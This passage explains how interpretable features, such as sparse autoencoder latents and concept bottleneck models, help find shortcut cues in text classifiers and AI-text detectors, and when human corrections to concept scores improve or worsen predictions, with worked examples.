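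The latent's automatic description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", would not lead anyone to check the full stops. The team found the fault by looking at where the latent fired, which is also how they inspected the dense head.

A third fault showed up in a latent that scored well on unrelated tasks. It identified short texts with an AUC of 1.000, and also had an AUC of about 0.99 on three tasks about the topic of a news story. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was tracking length. This kind of overlap is a useful clue, and it is harder to spot in dense heads because each task has its own weights. Even so, a builder could find this fault faster by training a classifier on text length alone.

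Kantamneni and colleagues concede that latents have one theoretical advantage, in that they separate the information a classifier uses into parts, while a dense head combines it into one score. If a company reads the messages that its dense head scores highest, most of them may be angry, mention a refund and contain a reference number from the web form, and the reader has to guess which of these affects the score. The formatting fault might have been hard to spot by reading the top-scoring examples, since it affected at most 15% of the prompts.

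### When nobody can say whether a cue is a fault

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built detectors of AI-written text from SAE latents, keeping only those whose descriptions predicted their activations well. Every classifier they trained was nearly perfect on a collection of academic peer reviews, so they suspected that the data contained accidental cues. The table shows how many reviews activated some of the most influential features.

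| Description of the feature | Human reviews | AI-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headings | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "See" used to refer the reader elsewhere | 42,744 | 755 |
| Closing bracket followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |

Because the features have names, a person can see that the classifier relies on formatting and decide whether to keep those features. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting quirk is legitimate evidence if AI-written text has it in every context. Whether to keep it depends on how the classifier will be used. A rule about double colons, for example, may work well on reviews from one version of one model and fail when the next version formats its headings differently.

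Simpler features would have raised the same suspicion. A classifier using about 930 countable style features, such as punctuation marks and function words, was also nearly perfect on these reviews.

Feature names help when a decision has to be justified. If a university tells a student only that a detector gave an essay a score of 0.97, the student has nothing specific to dispute. If the university says that the score came mostly from double colons after the headings, the student can point out that the course template uses them. The explanation may describe the classifier accurately and still be a poor reason to accuse anyone, but both sides can discuss it.

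### Names that mislead

This kind of justification is only as accurate as the descriptions of the latents. The latent that detects Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 is described as names of researchers, which would make a reader think the classifier detects scientists. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives another example, a latent that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles but was automatically described as "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to match that description did not activate it.

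More often, a description is too broad. Dugan and colleagues informally checked some of their features by writing search patterns to match the descriptions. About half of the descriptions were essentially perfect, and the rest also covered text on which the feature did not fire. For example, a feature might fire on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never occurs in the data without "Hello" before it, the description "the word Tom" gets a perfect score in testing, and the error appears only in use.

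In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to sort all 16,384 latents of one SAE with a visual tool. The researchers rated between 45% and 51% of the latents as well explained. For most of the others, they attributed the problem to the SAE itself, because the texts that activated those latents had no clear pattern in common. These percentages are rough because each researcher labelled only about 100 latents by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. On a reference set of fairly difficult latents, the hand-made labels had a macro F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's labels.

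In that study, one latent fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. The description of the "state" latent was accurate, but the gap in the description of the "sta" latent became obvious only when a researcher compared the two.

Reading the description first can also bias the reader. One of the researchers saw the suggested meaning "missing", found few matches in the example texts and rejected it. On a second look, the researcher noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. Kim and colleagues designed their tool to let people look for the pattern in the texts before seeing any description, and anyone reviewing a short formula can do the same.

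### Correcting a single decision

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections to their knee X-ray model by replacing predicted concepts with the values in the dataset, which mostly came from a single radiologist. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. They thought a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said that showing this would take careful studies with people. On bird photographs, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts (all the wing colours formed one group).

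In an example from De Santis and colleagues, their model, M-CBM, wrongly classified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, largely because it gave a high score to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero changed the prediction to the correct class. This is one chosen example, so it does not show how often such a correction works. In practice, a dermatologist would also have to notice that the nests were not there.

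Corrections like these change the model's estimate of a concept, not the concept itself. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may predict arthritis well without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can improve the diagnosis, but this does not mean that treating the swelling would help the arthritis.

### Why a correct correction can make things worse

The simplest reason is that two errors can cancel out. For example, the complaint classifier has weights of 2.0 for a refund, 1.5 for an angry tone and −2.5 for thanks, and an intercept of −1.0. Suppose a customer writes to thank the staff for a refund, and the model misses both the refund and the thanks. The table shows what happens as a person corrects the two errors one by one.

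| Corrected so far | Refund | Thanks | Log-odds | Probability of a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Refund | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Refund and thanks | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The message is not a complaint, and the model classified it correctly before any corrections. The first correction is accurate but makes the prediction wrong.

Leakage is a second reason. In the earlier example, a leaky model assigns a yellow-breasted bird to the first of two species if its "yellow breast" score is above 0.85, and to the second otherwise. If a person corrects every score to the true value of 1, the model assigns all the birds to the first species. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* explains such failures in the same way: the corrected score contains only what the concept means, so the extra information is lost.

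Koh and colleagues saw something similar in a joint model they trained with too much weight on the final label. Replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error. Unfortunately, they also found that corrections worked less well with a linear final layer, which people can read, than with a small neural network. They could not explain why.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied the effect of correcting only some of a model's concepts, as people usually would. Their bird models had 50 concepts and a side channel for unnamed information. In the ordinary version, correcting all 50 concepts made the predictions worse on average. Training the model to do well with fully corrected concepts solved that problem. But when the team corrected the concepts one at a time in random orders,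 in 91.2% of the orders the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections.

This happens partly because the side channel keeps its old value when a person changes a concept, so the final layer receives combinations that did not occur in training. The harm was greater when the concept list left out more of what determines the species. Verghese and colleagues added a training penalty for every correction that increases the loss, which reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The worst average increase in loss also fell, from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

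### Repairing the classifier instead of the case

Overwriting a concept's score fixes the prediction for one image but leaves the fault in the model. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) therefore let an expert delete unwanted concepts from the whole model, such as "beach" in a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Deletion alone is often not enough, because other concepts may carry part of the same signal, and a model that relied heavily on the background may have learned too little about the birds.

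Their method then retrains the model on reweighted images. It uses the scores of the deleted concepts to describe each image's background, and makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, so that background and class are unrelated. A small classifier estimates the probability η that a given pair of background and class comes from the shuffled copy. The image's weight in retraining is

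u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird on a beach is typical of the real data, so η might be 0.2 and the weight 0.25. A waterbird on grass might have an η of 0.8 and a weight of 4. The method also alters some of the typical images, for instance by pasting in a different background. Enouen and Galhotra report that retraining raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images by up to 26% over the original model. The concept names matter because the expert has to refer to specific concepts, and because the concept scores replace background labels that nobody collected.

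### Which benefits depend on names?

Correcting a decision through a concept does not require a bottleneck. Koh and colleagues doubted in 2020 that people could edit a dense network this way, because a probe that reads a concept from the activations does not show how to change that concept alone. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* offers a solution. It trains a probe q on a small set of images with concept labels, and then searches for new activations h′ that minimise

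λ × (error of q(h′) against the corrected concepts) + distance between h and h′

The rest of the network computes its prediction from the edited representation h′. On chest X-rays, dense networks fine-tuned for such edits responded to corrections better than concept bottleneck models did. A company can therefore keep its dense network for predictions and name concepts only where people need to make corrections, though it still needs some labels for those concepts.

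Finding faults in the data depends much less on having named features. A builder can start by reading the texts with the highest and lowest scores and those where the classifier's confident prediction differs from the label. The builder can also test how well length, punctuation or the last character predicts the class on its own. These checks would have caught the mislabelled sentences, the full stops, the length cue and probably the double colons. Named features are worth the extra work for faults that affect a small share of the data or overlap with legitimate signals, as the formatting rule did. None of these studies gave one group of reviewers the named features and another the dense head's scores, so nobody yet knows how many more faults the first group would find.
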